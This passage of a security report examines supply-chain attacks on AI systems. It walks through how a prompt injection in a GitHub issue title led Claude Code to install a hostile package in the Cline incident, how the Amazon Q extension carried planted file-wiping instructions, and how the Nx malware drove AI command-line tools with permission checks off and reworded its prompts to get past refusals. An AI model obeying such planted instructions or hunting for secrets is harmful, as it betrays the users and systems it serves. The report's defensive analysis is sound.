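The most accurate detector, skill-vetter, is a community project that no marketplace in the study used. Even its error rate would be a problem on a large marketplace. If it performed equally well on the 66,157 skills that Zhao and colleagues examined, it would catch about 583 malicious skills and wrongly block about 4,100 harmless ones, or about seven for each malicious skill it caught.

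Many false alarms come from behaviour that a skill needs in order to work. Detectors blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent its access key to the service that had issued the key. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a detector that also runs skills to see what they do. This detector wrongly classified five of 60 harmless skills as malicious, including a research tool that needed an access key and downloaded its installer from the web.

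ClawHub's scanners often disagree because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 73% of 206 skills that the marketplace's automated review judged malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged 7%. VirusTotal specialises in known malware, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three ClawHub scanners with two human reviewers on a sample of skills. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst flagged 22%. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 5% to 19%. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so these figures aren't detection rates for malware.

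### Permission limits, review and signatures

Unit 42 traces much of the danger to skills not being isolated from the agent's own authority. The insurer could run each skill in a container that holds no keys and can contact only approved addresses. The weather tool on ClawHub would then have had no settings file to steal. But a container wouldn't protect an employee who followed a skill's instructions and pasted a command into the computer's ordinary terminal.

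Strict limits also rule out many useful skills. Xiong and Zhang found signs of shell commands in 58% of the skills they could read and of network access in 57%. Their method matches text, so some of those skills may only mention shell commands or network access. Postmark-mcp had a legitimate need to send email, and it misused that permission.

Human review is practical for a company that uses only a few tools. The insurer's engineers could read each skill's instructions together with its scripts, pin the approved version and compare every update with it. The extra line in postmark-mcp would have stood out in that comparison. The engineers couldn't assume that other users had already checked a skill, since 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment in June.

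Signed descriptions would help against impersonation and later changes. If the insurer had accepted only email tools signed by Postmark, it would have rejected the npm package. ClawHub had proposed signatures for skills but had not introduced them when Koc and colleagues described its checks. In the meantime, the insurer could record a checksum of each tool description when it approves the tool, and have the framework refuse any description that no longer matches.

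As with signed models, a signature doesn't show that a description was honest, and it doesn't cover code that changes while the description stays the same. The insurer can pin a package that it runs itself, but it can't inspect an MCP server on another company's computers. For tools on such a server, it would have to limit the data the assistant sends and check any action the tools request before carrying it out.

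## Coding agents that install packages and act on public repositories

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software. It can usually run commands, including ones that install packages. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as bug reports, package documentation and comments on proposed changes. An attacker who plants an instruction in that text may be able to make the agent install something harmful. If the agent works on a project that other people install, the attacker may reach all of them too, so a prompt injection can become the first step of a supply-chain attack.

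Suppose the insurer's engineers use a coding agent to maintain the claims assistant. An attacker could target the text that agent reads, or the agents that maintain any of the assistant's several hundred packages. The second kind of attack appears to have happened in February 2026 to Cline, itself a coding agent.

### A triage assistant that anyone could instruct

Cline is open-source and has more than 5 million installations. Most users run it as an extension to a code editor, but its developers also publish a command-line version on npm. They take bug reports through GitHub issues, which anyone with an account can post.

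On 21 December 2025 they automated the first response to these reports. Whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub started a temporary machine on which Anthropic's Claude Code read the issue and replied. The issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run any command on the machine. Rizwan (2026) concedes in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, that this effectively gave every GitHub user the same access.

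The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the weakness within days and later described it in *Clinejection*. He tested the first step on his own copy of the project, with his own Anthropic key. In an issue title, he wrote that Claude needed to install a helper tool before it could continue. The tool contained a script that npm ran automatically during installation, before Claude could inspect it. Claude installed the tool in every test.

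### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

Controlling the triage machine wasn't enough to publish anything. The triage job could read Cline's code and write on issues, but it couldn't change the code, and the only secret it held directly was the Anthropic key. Cline's developers had followed the usual advice to keep publishing credentials out of a job that reads public text.

The job did share a cache with other jobs, including the one that published a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores files such as installed packages so that each job doesn't have to download them again. On GitHub, any job that runs on a project's main branch can write to it. Khan explained how an attacker could use the cache to get from one job to the other:

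1. The attacker opens an issue that makes Claude run a script on the triage machine.
2. The script fills the cache with junk. A job can't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes.
3. The script saves altered files under the names that the nightly job will look for.
4. The nightly job loads those files and runs the attacker's code, this time on a machine that holds the publishing credentials.

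GitHub made the second step easier a month before Cline introduced its assistant. On 20 November 2025, GitHub began removing excess entries immediately instead of once a day.

The credentials Cline used to publish test versions could also publish production versions. Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, which distribute editor extensions, tie each credential to a publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, Cline published its test and production versions as the same package. One bug report could therefore have led to an update for all of Cline's users.

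### What the researcher showed and what the attacker did

Khan demonstrated only the first step in his copy of Cline. He worked out the rest from the project's configuration and from his experience with Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate this kind of cache attack. The evidence about the real attacker comes mostly from traces left on GitHub.

Michael Bargury searched an archive of public GitHub activity with Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, and found a since-deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely followed Khan's tests (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). Khan had left his test copy public, so a stranger could have read the tests there. The account that opened the issue had a name that imitated GitHub's own automation, with one letter changed. It had copied Cline's repository 12 minutes before opening the issue, and closed the issue about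 five minutes after opening it.

| Step | Khan's work | Evidence of the real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Making Claude run a stranger's script | Worked in every test on his own copy | An issue on 28 January used the same method |
| Altering the cache | Explained from Cline's configuration | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of Khan's tool |
| Stealing the credentials | Explained from Cline's configuration | Someone used a valid npm token on 17 February |
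| Publishing an altered version | Not attempted | Version 2.3.0 appeared on npm on 17 February |

The order of events fits an attack that began with the issue, but nobody has recovered the script or shown how the token left Cline's systems. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. Bargury is highly confident that the same person carried out every step, which seems a little stronger than the evidence allows.

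Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a common version of the story, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published it. If Bargury's dates are right, the attacker had already used the flaw 12 days before Khan's article appeared, and only the altered release came afterwards.

### What version 2.3.0 installed

The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added line that made npm install OpenClaw, the open-source agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. By then, the altered version had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). That count includes downloads by automated systems as well as people, and is far smaller than the 119,000 downloads of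 LiteLLM's malicious versions in March.

Security companies disagree about how dangerous the addition was. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells tools to detect such releases, warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service through which an attacker could run commands and read passwords. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the altered package neither installed nor started that service, and he rated the impact as low. Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once someone has set it up, so Plate's point is more specific to this release. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the added line fetched the latest version, which by mid-February was presumably newer.

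The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), also rates the severity as low. This rating reflects the harm done more than the harm the attacker could have done with the same token. The attacker might have published password-stealing malware, as others did with LiteLLM. An installed agent could also serve as malware itself. The researcher Yuval Zacharia, quoted by Snyk, observes that an attacker who could send instructions to such an agent would need no other malicious program.

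Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point. The attacker had used the same account to try a different attack on a test repository of the software company New Relic a day before targeting Cline. The attacker's addition to Cline was harmless, which is consistent with Bargury's view, but it still put unwanted software on thousands of machines. Nobody has identified the attacker.

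### Forty-seven days of warnings

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a developer on 8 January, sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. None of this led to a fix. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage assistant within 30 minutes.

Cline then tried to replace its publishing credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team checked its work on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

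The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for npm and Open VSX. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked everything. The attacker used the token six days later, 47 days after Khan's first report. Rizwan says the company now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page. Later that year, LiteLLM also failed to revoke an exposed key, with worse results.

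Cline had correctly replaced the two credentials for its editor extension on 9 February. It later compared every release since 21 December with its source code or its release records and found no other unauthorised version. Cline did this audit itself, but outsiders can repeat much of it because the packages and the code are public.

### Destructive instructions in Amazon Q

The Cline attacker probably used an AI agent to get the publishing credentials. In two incidents in the summer of 2025, attackers gained access by ordinary means and then tried to use AI agents against the people who had installed the software.

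The first involved Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, whose extension for the VS Code editor is open-source. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with too many permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the added text contained instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

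The attacker told 404 Media that they had proposed a change and wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates that change to 13 July and the release to 17 July. It also repeats the attacker's claim that Amazon simply handed over administrator access. AWS's statement confirms that a token was too powerful but doesn't mention anyone handing over access.

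AWS found that the instructions never ran because of a syntax error in the attacker's code. Only that error, deliberate or not, made the attack fail, so the incident shows little about whether the agent would have obeyed. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and told users to delete it because it still contained the code. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that figure covers all versions, so it isn't the number of people who received 1.84.0.

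### Nx and the AI tools on victims' machines

The second incident did much more damage. Nx is a set of tools for building JavaScript software that is installed about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours.

The Nx attackers got in through the title of a proposed code change, much as Cline's attacker apparently used the title of an issue, though no AI model read the title here. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), a job that checked the wording of titles inserted them into a command without first making them safe, so commands in a title could run. The job also had permission to change the repository, an old GitHub default that Nx had never altered. The attackers used the job to run a modified version of the publishing process, which sent them the project's npm token.

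The malware used ordinary code to search for passwords and keys. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with its permission checks turned off and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets. It then uploaded what it had found to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where the attackers and anyone else could read it.

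Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets made public this way. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the first batch of leaked data.

The AI tools contributed little to this. Wiz found that only about half of the victims had one installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and a default setting that limits Gemini to the current project stopped almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases, the tools searched only the Nx folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian, another security company, similarly found that 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list.

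Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI tools selected, while the whole attack exposed more than 2,000. The attackers seem to have noticed the problem, because they rewrote their request at least twice during the four hours. One version claimed that the search was an authorised security test, which led to more refusals. These results apply to the models of August 2025. A newer model might search more thoroughly, but it might also refuse more often.

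| | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Nx, August 2025 | Cline, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | GitHub token with too many permissions | Commands in a title, run by an ordinary script | Probably instructions in a title, read by Claude |
| Intended use of AI on victims' machines | Deleting files and cloud resources | Finding files that contain secrets | Unknown; installed an agent |
| Result | Code failed to run | Over 1,700 users' secrets made public | About 4,000 downloads; no known theft |

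Nx could fix its title check by making the script treat the title as data. Snyk recommends that developers similarly clean any text from strangers before it reaches an AI agent. No such cleaning is reliable for a language model, so limiting the agent's permissions matters more.

### Package names that models invent

A coding agent can also install malware without reading any hostile text. Language models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that don't exist. Suppose the insurer's engineers ask for code to read scanned invoices, and the agent tries to install a nonexistent package called invoice-scan-reader. The installation would normally fail, but if an attacker has already registered that name on PyPI, the agent will install the attacker's package.

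The attacker has to predict the package name a model will invent. This would be almost impossible if models invented a different name each time, but a name that recurs for the same kind of request is worth registering. To find such names, an attacker can ask a model many ordinary programming questions and check which suggested packages are missing from the registry.

An agent that searches the registry before installing a package would find out if the package doesn't exist. The search gives much less protection once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then appears in the results with a description the attacker wrote. The agent would also need to check how old the package is, who published it and whether other projects use it. A person might check these things before installing it, but an agent with permission to install packages may finish before anyone has looked.

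*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports that attackers actively exploit package names that models invent, citing earlier work by security researchers. The paper's own measurements cover agents' configuration files, so they don't show how often current models invent names or how many people have installed malware this way. The Nx and Cline incidents are much better evidence of harm, but in both, the attackers used the genuine package's name.

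### Shared instructions and AI reviewers

Editing the configuration files that Madatha did measure is another way to influence coding agents. Many projects include a file of written instructions for the agent on how to format code, which packages to prefer and which commands to run. Anyone who can edit the file can change what the agent does in that project.

Madatha examined 6,145 such files in 10,008 public repositories. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs the two files belonged to different organisations. If an attacker got a harmful instruction into a popular file, other developers might therefore spread it by copying the file. No installer would alert them to a later correction, as with the code that inference servers copied from one another. More than half of the files had never changed since being added.

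Fewer than 1% of the files set limits on what the agent could do, compared with 33% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. Madatha considers this comparison weak because his software found only 31 genuine examples and may have missed others. Developers can also set an agent's permissions elsewhere, so an agent may have limits even if its file sets none.

Companies have begun to use AI to check packages before installing them, which gives attackers a reason to include text meant to mislead the AI. A malicious package could, for example, contain a comment saying that a suspicious function is safe. *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026) reports that Microsoft has seen attempted prompt injections against AI tools in code repositories, and that Amazon expects more packages to contain them. Wes found no public proof that the North Korean groups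 behind many malicious npm packages have used such text to get a package past an AI reviewer. It is not known how often such text has changed a reviewer's verdict.

### Separating the agent from secrets and releases

The most important control is to keep secrets out of reach of any job that reads public text, including through indirect routes. Cline's triage job held no publishing credentials, but it could write to a cache that the publishing job trusted. Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle those credentials. Khan also recommended separate package names and accounts for test versions, so that a stolen test credential couldn't publish the real product.

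An agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need to run commands. If the insurer used one to read complaints about its website, the agent could return one label from a fixed list, such as "payments" or "login", and ordinary software could pass the complaint to the right team. An instruction hidden in a complaint might lead to the wrong label, but it couldn't make the agent install anything. Cline removed its assistant entirely, and Rizwan says any replacement will have read-only access and no way to run commands.

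A person should also approve each release, in a way that an attacker with a stolen token can't avoid. Cline told Khan that its production releases already needed a maintainer's approval, but the attacker bypassed the release process by publishing directly to npm. Nx now requires someone to approve every release with a second login factor. It has also stopped using permanent npm tokens and publishes through a direct link between its release pipeline and the registry. Plate advises other projects to turn off publication by token as well, since an unused token is still dangerous if npm accepts it. Nx's second factor is important because in LiteLLM's October attack, the approvals came from stolen tokens.

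The approver also has to review the changes. Someone who compared version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q with the previous version could have read the instruction to delete files, which was in plain English.

For agents that only use other people's packages, the simplest protection is to restrict what they can install. The insurer could let its coding agent install only packages from an approved list and ask an engineer about anything else. This would block a package with an invented name even if an attacker had registered it. The engineers could also run the agent on an isolated machine that doesn't hold their passwords, and turn off the scripts that npm runs during installation. Both the Nx malware and the unwanted copy of OpenClaw depended on those scripts. Some legitimate packages need them too, so an engineer would have to allow a few exceptions.

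StepSecurity sells a check that rejects npm packages less than two days old. It would have blocked the altered versions of Nx and Cline, which were available for only hours. A two-day delay would have been too short for Amazon Q's extension, because AWS published its warning six days after the release.

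## How far reliance on open source increases the risk

Langflow, LiteLLM, Nx and Cline are all open-source projects, and attackers used each of them to reach the people who had installed it. The case against relying on open source has four parts. A system built from open-source components contains far more of them than one team could write. The company has to trust the maintainers of every component to protect their accounts. Many other companies use the same components, so one successful attack can reach them all. And attackers can study the code and configuration in advance, as Khan did when he worked out a route to Cline's publishing credentials from the project's public configuration.

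AI agents may make this worse. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026) predicts that agents will deploy vulnerable or malicious open-source components faster and at a larger scale than people do. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, and its example of an agent installing a package that gives attackers hidden access is invented. The Cline and Nx attacks show that the danger is real, but they don't show how much agents add to it.

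### The arithmetic for 300 components

Suppose the insurer's assistant has 300 components, and each has a 0.05% chance per year, or one in 2,000, of delivering malicious code to the insurer. If the components are independent, the formula for repeated prompt injections also gives the chance that at least one component delivers malicious code:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

That is about one year in seven, from a risk that looks negligible for any single component.

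Both inputs are uncertain. SANS, a security training organisation, cites a conference talk that put the average at over 1,100 dependencies for a JavaScript project and about 60 for a Python project. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) uses an average of about 180 per application, while Black Duck's audits found 1,180. The table shows how much the result depends on the values chosen.

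| Components | Yearly chance of 0.01% each | 0.05% each | 0.2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6% | 3% | 11% |
| 180 | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| 300 | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 1,180 | 11% | 45% | 91% |

The 0.05% is only an illustration, but it can be roughly checked against npm data. *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that ReversingLabs, a security company, found that the Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 1,000 npm packages in 2025. Sonatype puts the number of packages on npm at 5.59 million, so the worm hit about 0.02% of them. The insurer's components could face a higher risk than the average npm package, because millions of npm packages have few users and attackers would gain little by compromising them.

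The insurer also has to download a compromised package before somebody removes it. LiteLLM's malicious October release was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes. A company that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, would have had a 7% chance of getting it. One that fetched it every hour would certainly have got it, and one that never updated automatically would have been safe. *p* therefore depends on how often the insurer updates its packages as well as on the maintainers' security.

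### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each component is compromised independently, but attackers use what they steal through one component to compromise others. The Linux news site LWN calls Trivy "just a stepping stone" to other projects, including LiteLLM. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers also took over a publisher's account for Lightning, a popular Python package for training models. According to Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index*, their malware stole credentials and was designed to publish malicious versions of any other projects those credentials gave access to.

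In a simple model, each compromised package leads on average to *R* others. If *R* is less than 1, one initial theft eventually compromises an average of 1/(1 − *R*) packages, or two when *R* is 0.5. If the extra compromised packages were scattered randomly across the registry, *p* would then double to 0.1% and the insurer's yearly risk would rise from 14% to 26%. In practice they are often related, because one maintainer may publish many related packages. The insurer's chance of having any incident would then rise by less, but an incident could affect several of its components at once. If *R* is above 1, as with a worm, the spread has no such limit.

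Companies that share components also have incidents at the same time. If 1,000 insurers each had a 14% yearly risk of an incident, and those risks were independent, about 140 insurers would have one in a typical year. If they all ran the same 300 components and updated them at the same moment, all 1,000 would have an incident in 14% of years, and none would in the rest. The average number of incidents is the same, but the second case is much harder to recover from because every insurer would need the same few specialists in the same week.

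Mini Shai-Hulud came closer to the second case. The packages it compromised had over 518 million downloads in total, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, though that figure doesn't count infected machines. OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, confirmed that the attack had compromised two employees' devices. A later wave of similar malware hit 32 of Red Hat's packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

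A component's popularity also affects *p*, because attackers will put more effort into a package that reaches thousands of companies. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* found that malicious packages with many downloads became more common in the first five months of 2026. Mini Shai-Hulud accounted for almost all of the surge from late April onwards, so the trend may owe more to one group's success than to a general change. Popular packages also have more people watching them, and the formula has no term for that either.

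### How one package reaches projects that never chose it

The day after the March attack on LiteLLM, FutureSearch, whose researcher had found the malware, measured how far it could have spread. Its *LiteLLM Hack* identified 2,337 PyPI packages that listed LiteLLM as a dependency and checked which versions of LiteLLM each would accept. *Have you been pwned?*, also from FutureSearch, explains that the analysis used the version limits in force during the attack, before maintainers tightened them.

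| Versions of LiteLLM the package accepted | Packages | Could install a malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range with a maximum that still included the malicious versions | 383 | Yes |
| A range that ended before them | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

The first three rows add up to 2,054 packages, or 88%. Suppose an analyst at the insurer had installed one of these packages, an agent framework that accepted any LiteLLM version from 1.80 upwards. The installer would have selected 1.82.8, the newest version that met this condition. Pinning the framework's version wouldn't have helped, because the condition was inside the framework.

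The analyst would have been safe with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in a project, including the transitive ones. But a lock file protects only the project that uses it, so even if the framework's developers had used one, their users would still have received the newest LiteLLM.

The 88% is a share of packages, so it is a poor measure of how many people were infected. A package that nobody uses counts as much as a popular framework, and only people who made a fresh installation during the attack could have received the malware. On the other hand, FutureSearch traced only direct dependencies, so the 2,337 doesn't include a program that used the analyst's framework, though that program would also have been exposed.

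FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes. PyPI's own record puts both figures higher, but FutureSearch's breakdown by installer is still useful. The malicious versions went mostly to users of pip, which picks the newest version by default. The safe versions went more often to users of uv, another installer, which FutureSearch attributes to lock files.

Most of the 2,054 maintainers were probably not careless in leaving the version range open. An open range lets security fixes arrive automatically, and a developer can't install two packages in the same environment if they require different exact versions of LiteLLM.

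Attackers also use dependencies deliberately. Sonatype reports that in the second quarter of 2026, attackers compromised packages from the Mastra project and added a malicious dependency named easy-day-js. Developers who installed the Mastra packages also received easy-day-js, though they had never heard of it.

### How many malicious packages there are

Published counts of malicious packages can differ by a factor of about 45. Sonatype logged 454,648 new ones in 2025 on npm, PyPI, Hugging Face and two other sites. ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 malicious open-source packages in the same year.

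Much of the difference probably comes from what each company calls malicious. In Sonatype's count, 55.9% of the packages were registry abuse, such as junk published to collect rewards from a cryptocurrency scheme. Another 27.5% were merely unwanted, a category that includes empty packages. Only 3.9%, or about 17,700 packages, stole secrets such as passwords and keys.

A single campaign can also change the total. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* counts 394,877 malicious packages in the last three months of 2025, largely because of one automated campaign. In the first quarter of 2026, the count fell by 94% to 21,764 (Sonatype, 2026). About 4,200 of those stole secrets, which is close to the 2025 quarterly average for such packages, so the threat that matters most to the insurer had hardly changed.

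Sonatype's running total reached 1,346,867 at the end of March and more than 1.8 million at the end of June. The March total was about 114,000 higher than the total at the end of 2025, although Sonatype reported only 21,764 new packages in between. The March total starts in 2017 and the end-of-2025 total in 2019, which might explain some of the gap.

Counts also depend on where each company looks. AWS (2026) lists 188,550 malicious packages that Amazon's researchers had identified by 13 May, but only 12 of them were on PyPI. ReversingLabs found 891 there in 2025 alone, so Amazon's low figure must reflect how its researchers searched more than how many malicious packages PyPI contained.

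Sonatype, ReversingLabs and Amazon all sell tools that detect or block such packages, and reporting large numbers of them helps sales. Sonatype concedes that volume alone is a poor measure of risk. Independent researchers have also found mistakes in existing datasets of malicious packages. For *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), three experts reviewed 7,787 package versions that such datasets labelled malicious and judged 1,367 (18%) to be harmless.

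Few of these packages would have reached the insurer, whose engineers have no reason to install an empty package or one built for spam. Takeovers of genuine packages are a greater danger. To separate them from the rest, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts an npm package as attacked only if it had at least three apparently clean versions more than 30 days before the first malicious one, and if npm removed at least one malicious version.

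He also reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. One was the March 2026 takeover of axios, a widely used package for web requests. He selected these cases from public accounts and took only one or two packages from each large campaign, so they show how takeovers happen but are not a full count.

### Openness or shared use?

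Malware seems to be concentrated on one open registry, npm, so openness is probably not the main cause. Sonatype found over 99% of the malware it logged in 2025 on npm, which had about 70% of the packages and 81% of the downloads on the four registries it compares. Sonatype suggests that attackers prefer npm because the registry doesn't check who is entitled to a name and because developers' tools favour the newest versions. However, Sonatype runs Maven Central, a registry for Java, so it isn't a neutral judge of the others, and the spam campaign inflated npm's share.

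ReversingLabs found 43% less malware on PyPI in 2025 than in 2024, although PyPI was just as open in both years. The company attributes the drop to compulsory two-factor login and trusted publishing, which lets a project's release pipeline publish without a permanent password, according to Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis*. It isn't clear whether the improvement lasted. Sonatype's figures imply about 3,900 malicious packages on PyPI in the first quarter of 2026 alone, but the two companies count so differently that this may not be a real increase.

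Proprietary suppliers can spread an attack in the same way. Optimizely sells a service that runs its own code on customers' websites to test which version of a site works better. On 16 November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in the service to add malicious code, which reached at least 178 websites over about 16 hours. *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* (Cimpanu, 2026) lists CNN, the BBC, HSBC and Zoom among them.

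The attacker changed the code during the day. The first version replaced cryptocurrency addresses that visitors copied, so that payments went to the attacker. Later versions collected card details, took screenshots and tried to install malware on older iPhones. Hudson Rock, the security company that analysed the data stolen through LiteLLM, found versions of the script on three other commercial platforms, where it spread much less.

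The attack lasted more than six times as long as either LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI. Three incidents are too few to show that open-source projects respond faster, but the Optimizely case shows that an attacker can reach many companies through a supplier whose product isn't open source. Kaspersky's forecast, as reported by IT-Online, mentions similar attacks in 2026 through the official websites and update servers of Notepad++, which is open source, and of Daemon Tools and CPU-Z, which aren't.

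In October 2026 a fault at one company affected both open and closed software. eMudhra issues certificates, which programs use to check that they have reached a genuine website. It had created eight of its certificates in a way that let anyone work out their private keys and use them to impersonate other sites. Browser makers blocked the certificates through lists that browsers already check. But many other programs carry their own copy of the list of trusted issuers, and Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, reports that dozens of package managers, programming languages and certificate collections had to publish new versions. Their developers had all relied on eMudhra, and its mistake had nothing to do with open source.

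These cases suggest that shared use and automatic delivery explain most of an attack's reach. Openness contributes more narrowly, by letting strangers publish packages and letting attackers read a project's release process before they attack it.

Attacks on open-source software are easier to count than attacks on closed software. Anyone can download the packages on a public registry and count the malicious ones, but outsiders usually learn about tampering with a closed product only when the supplier or a victim reports it. A higher count for open source could therefore reflect more attacks, more complete records or both. A fair study would compare products that do the same job and have similar numbers of users, and would track how long each flaw or malicious release stayed in use.

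If the insurer replaced LiteLLM with a commercial gateway, that product would very probably contain open-source packages too, as 98% of the codebases in Black Duck's audits did. Its supplier might check them more carefully than the insurer could. But the insurer might not know which packages they were, so *n* would be no smaller and would be harder to work out. If the insurer wrote its own gateway, it would rely on fewer suppliers but would add mistakes of its own.

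### What users gain from open source

Outsiders can examine an open-source package without the supplier's permission. In March, FutureSearch was the first to report the malicious LiteLLM release to PyPI, and by 12:30 UTC, less than two hours after the first upload, it had identified both bad versions (FutureSearch (2026)). A crash alerted its researcher by luck, but the company could find the cause because the package was public, and a day later it used public dependency records to measure the exposure.

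LiteLLM published a root cause analysis two days after the October attack and has since described why its earlier protections failed (LiteLLM (2026)). Optimizely had said two days after the attack on it that it had fixed the flaw, but not exactly what the flaw was. This difference comes from the companies' choices, though, since an open-source licence doesn't oblige anyone to explain a security failure.

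Users can also repair open-source code themselves. While Langflow had no working fix, a company with capable engineers could have made the change that the project's advisory recommended on the first day. Customers of a closed product would have had to turn it off or wait for a fix.

Being able to inspect code protects users only if someone actually inspects it, and people who inspect the wrong copy can miss an attack. For example, an engineer who read only LiteLLM's source code in October would have missed the malicious files in the package.

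Open-weight models remove some other dependencies. Kaspersky warns that new rules in the countries where popular AI models are made could restrict the models' use abroad and stop business processes without any attack. An insurer with an open-weight model on its own machines could keep processing routine claims if its commercial provider cut it off. It would still depend on the open-source inference server, and on its own staff to keep that server secure.

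### AI that looks for flaws in public code

Maintainers and attackers can run the same AI tools on the same public code. A maintainer who finds a flaw can fix it for every user with one release, while an attacker who finds it first has to use it before someone else reports it. If the tools became good enough to find most of the serious flaws in a project, maintainers would benefit more, since each fix leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to find. Closing the code makes flaws harder for attackers to find, but it also keeps out most of the researchers who would report them.

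AI systems can cause harm here without a human attacker. During tests, agents have already acted against open-source projects and the sites that host them.

Maintainers benefit only if they have time to deal with the reports. CleanStart (2026), which sells checked versions of open-source components, cites a review of 47 leading projects outside npm. In 40% of them, a small number of developers had made most of the changes. An AI tool can produce a hundred reports overnight, but those few people have to work out which ones are real, write the fixes and check that the fixes don't break anything.

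The number of known flaws is already rising quickly. CleanStart reports that the average audited codebase had 581 vulnerabilities, up from 280, while the share of codebases with at least one rose only from 86% to 87%. Some of the increase may come from AI tools, but larger codebases and better scanning would have the same effect. Sonatype found that 65% of open-source flaws with a CVE number had no severity score in the US National Vulnerability Database, which makes it harder for companies to decide which to fix first.

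A fix also has to reach the people who need it. About 95% of the vulnerable components that developers downloaded already had a fixed version, according to registry data that CleanStart cites. Finding more flaws would do little for those developers and could even hurt them. Attackers can compare the fixed version with the old one to identify the flaw, and AI makes that comparison faster.

AI could help with updating too, but a model that relies on its training data may be wrong about which versions exist. When Sonatype asked a leading model to recommend upgrades, nearly 28% of the versions it suggested didn't exist. CleanStart reports that giving models live data from the registry cut their high-risk and critical-risk recommendations by about 70%.

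For now, AI bug-finding probably helps companies that update promptly and use well-staffed projects, and harms those that don't. The insurer's assistant could rely on both a gateway whose paid developers publish a fix within days and an invoice-reading package maintained by one volunteer who is away for the month.

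## Controls on shared components and what they cost

The insurer can decide which versions of other people's packages it installs, how soon it installs them, and what they can access once they run, but it can't decide how well those projects are staffed. Other controls protect the accounts and pipelines that publish the packages, so they work only if the maintainers adopt them.

### Pinning with checksums

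A lock file fixes the version of every package, but it also needs a checksum for each file so that the installer can reject any file the engineers haven't approved. Many developers record their packages with the command "pip freeze", but PyPI warns that the output isn't a lock file because it contains only names and versions.

Pinning only the version number gives less protection because one version can consist of several files, usually for different operating systems. The malicious LiteLLM release in October had seven files. Until July 2026, a project could add files to a version even years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen credential could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version, and some users who had pinned only the version number could have received it.

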